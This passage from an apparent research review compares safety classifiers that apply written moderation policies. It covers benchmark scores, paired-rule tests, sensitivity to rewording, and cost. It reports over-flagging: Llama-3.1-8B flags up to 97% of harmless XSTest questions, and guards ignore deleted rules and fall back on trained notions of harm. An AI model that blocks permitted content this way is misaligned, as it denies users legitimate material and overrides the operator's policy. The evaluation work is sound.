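A test of whether a classifier can adapt to new policies should use rules that its developers kept out of training, for the same reason that LODO keeps out whole datasets. Hoover and colleagues wrote such a test, with 543 conversations and a median of ten rules per policy. Some of its policies permit content that guards usually flag. For example, a medical service may allow anatomical terms. The middle column below is an average over six ordinary safety benchmarks.

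| Model | F1, safety benchmarks | F1, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 outperform the general model Qwen3-8B on ordinary safety benchmarks but do far worse than it on new rules. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because many of the new rules concern discounts or the length of a reply, which have nothing to do with harm.

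A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause because Hoover and colleagues varied only the training data, using different mixtures to train copies of Qwen3-4B. Safety data alone raised F1 on the new rules only from 26.7 to 33.3, while the varied policies alone raised it to 75.4. The varied policies also raised F1 on the WildGuard safety benchmark from 41.0 to 68.0, although they contained no safety taxonomy, so learning to apply many different rules carried over to safety.

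Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on their separate test taxonomy, where it reached an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Every text in the test describes some kind of harm, and the model has to decide whether it is the kind in the question. In the validation version, the untrained base model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for about 62% of the items. A model that recognised harm perfectly but ignored the question would always answer "yes" and get an F1 of about 77, so the scores above are less impressive than they look. Shieldstral scored only 61.1 on this version after training on public safety data alone, but 88.7 in its final form, so the generated pairs of questions evidently taught it to use the question. However, the new categories mostly cover familiar subjects, so the test measures how well a model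 applies new boundaries more than how well it applies new kinds of rule.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the real moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. They labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts, many with images, and gave the models either short category descriptions or the full policy. The full policy raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that the general models flagged. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60. Llama Guard scored 0.14, while the general model it is built on scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but a gap as large as Llama Guard's is harder to explain that way.

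A guard with a fixed taxonomy can still do well on new rules that resemble those in its taxonomy. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard, includes 27 rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2's F1 ranged from 0.05 on one of these rules to 0.82 on another, so an average over many rules would not show which ones a guard can't enforce.

### The same message under opposite rules

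A model can score well on new rules while ignoring them if most violations in the test would count as harmful under any policy. Pairs like the lock-picking question prevent this by presenting each message twice, once under a rule that forbids it and once under a rule that allows it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets one of each pair right and scores 50%, regardless of what it has learned about harm.

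*PolicyShiftGuard* uses a stricter score for images, which counts a pair only if both verdicts are correct. It also reports results separately for policy definitions held out of training. The two ways of scoring treat some models very differently:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the policy in half the pairs, ignores it in the rest | 75% | 50% |
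| Always follows the policy | 100% | 100% |

*SingGuard* reports that under changed rules, its own model with written reasoning is 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. The project's benchmark has equal numbers of messages that stay safe, stay unsafe, become safe and become unsafe under the new rules. A model that applied the usual notion of harm perfectly but ignored the new rules would therefore score 50%, so 74.2% is only about halfway between ignoring the rules and following them every time.

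Another way to create a pair is to delete a rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the rules each conversation broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

DynaGuard depends on having some kind of policy. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, its F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6 because it let nearly everything through. When they removed only the relevant rule, it usually still flagged the conversation. It seems to have learned that a certain kind of conversation is probably a violation if it comes with a list of rules. This is a shortcut that DynaGuard's good score on new rules didn't reveal. Li and colleagues were developing a competing guard, but their finding is specific enough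 for others to check.

A test that keeps the rule and changes the message is easier to pass than one that does the reverse. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses PluRule, which pairs two comments from the same Reddit discussion, one that breaks a named rule of the forum and one that doesn't. If the comment that breaks the rule also tends to be ruder, a model can choose correctly without using the rule.

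### Rewording the rules

A model's verdict should change when the rules change, but not when the rules are only reworded. A model can easily pass either test alone for the wrong reason. For example, one that ignores the policy will give the same verdict however the rules are worded.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both tests on prompted judges of AI agents. Three annotators checked that each rewritten policy kept its meaning. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times so they could subtract chance changes. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving exceptions out of the rules and into a section at the front was the most disruptive edit for three of the four small models tested.

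Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In Weng and colleagues' figures, judges reacted much more strongly to meaningful edits than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that the two reactions are comparable. Half of the cases they drew from their main benchmark were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full benchmark, so verdicts on ordinary cases are probably more stable. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often under rewording than under repetition.

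Older and smaller models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the wording of the instructions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless questions in XSTest with one version of the instructions and 49% with a paraphrase. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered the rate to 33%. The same paraphrase changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 21% to 24%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 34% to 35%.

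The order of a policy's rules shouldn't matter unless the policy gives some of them priority. When Li and colleagues rearranged the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77%. GuardReasoner-3B improved from 60.7% to 67.1%, so the original order had lowered its score.

### Arguments about policy-reading models

A service can change its rules quickly if its model reads the policy, and services with different needs can share one model. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of material that suits security researchers but would do harm on a mental health service. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for every risk. These developers still need some labelled messages to test whether a new rule works as intended.

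Another advantage is that the model states its reasons, so a moderator can compare the cited rule with the message. These citations carry some information about how a model judged. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which rules supported their verdicts. The correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.82 where their verdicts agreed and 0.58 where they differed. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

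Cost is a possible objection. Running Gemini 3.5 on the 4,000 posts in the full Bluesky benchmark cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt contained. At the higher figure, a million posts would cost about $12,000, though messages without images should be cheaper. Longer policies increase the cost, and Meta's is more than 26,000 words long.

Smaller models weaken this objection considerably. Shieldstral produces a single token, and DynaGuard's F1 on new rules drops by only 0.6 points without written reasoning. Li and colleagues' own guard replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, and runs about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with full reasoning. A layered system also saves money but is somewhat less flexible, because a first stage trained under the old rules may let through messages that the new rules forbid.

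OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A service with a stable policy and heavy traffic has good reason to train one. A model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, makes more sense for rules that change often or apply to few messages.

Sensitivity to wording is manageable because an operator can apply one version of the policy to every message. But even a stylistic edit to the policy could change verdicts across the service, so the operator should test each new version on a fixed set of messages, including some whose labels should stay the same.

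The most serious objection is that models fall back on notions of harm from their earlier training. DynaGuard's failure to respond to a deleted rule and Llama Guard's poor results on Bluesky both support this objection. Developers can reply that the fault lies in particular training data, since SingGuard and Shieldstral learned from examples in which the rule or question determined the label. The 82% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning also shows that a small general model can follow rules more closely than a specialised guard, though it still kept the wrong verdict in nearly a fifth of cases. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study of moderation and human rights, adds that most platforms fine-tune existing foundation models, so choices made in training one foundation model affect many platforms at once. If the children's service and the locksmiths' forum both used the same foundation model,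 what that model learned about lock-picking in training could influence the verdicts on both.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

In 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took public comments on the use of language models in moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board is concerned that language models could in effect decide what speech stays online without human rights at the core of the decision. It also mentions bias, hallucinations and crises that develop faster than companies can adjust their systems. The Board wants companies to explain how they align the models with human rights standards and to regularly audit their actual performance, so that people can correct and retrain the models. It considers independent oversight necessary whether people or AI systems do the moderating.

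One of the comments came from CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), CyberWell accepts that language models could help platforms review more content and explain decisions better, but doubts that they will reliably recognise coded language, where every word looks harmless. It also asks for consistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. An auditor could test this by submitting the same post under the same policy and changing only the account's number of followers.
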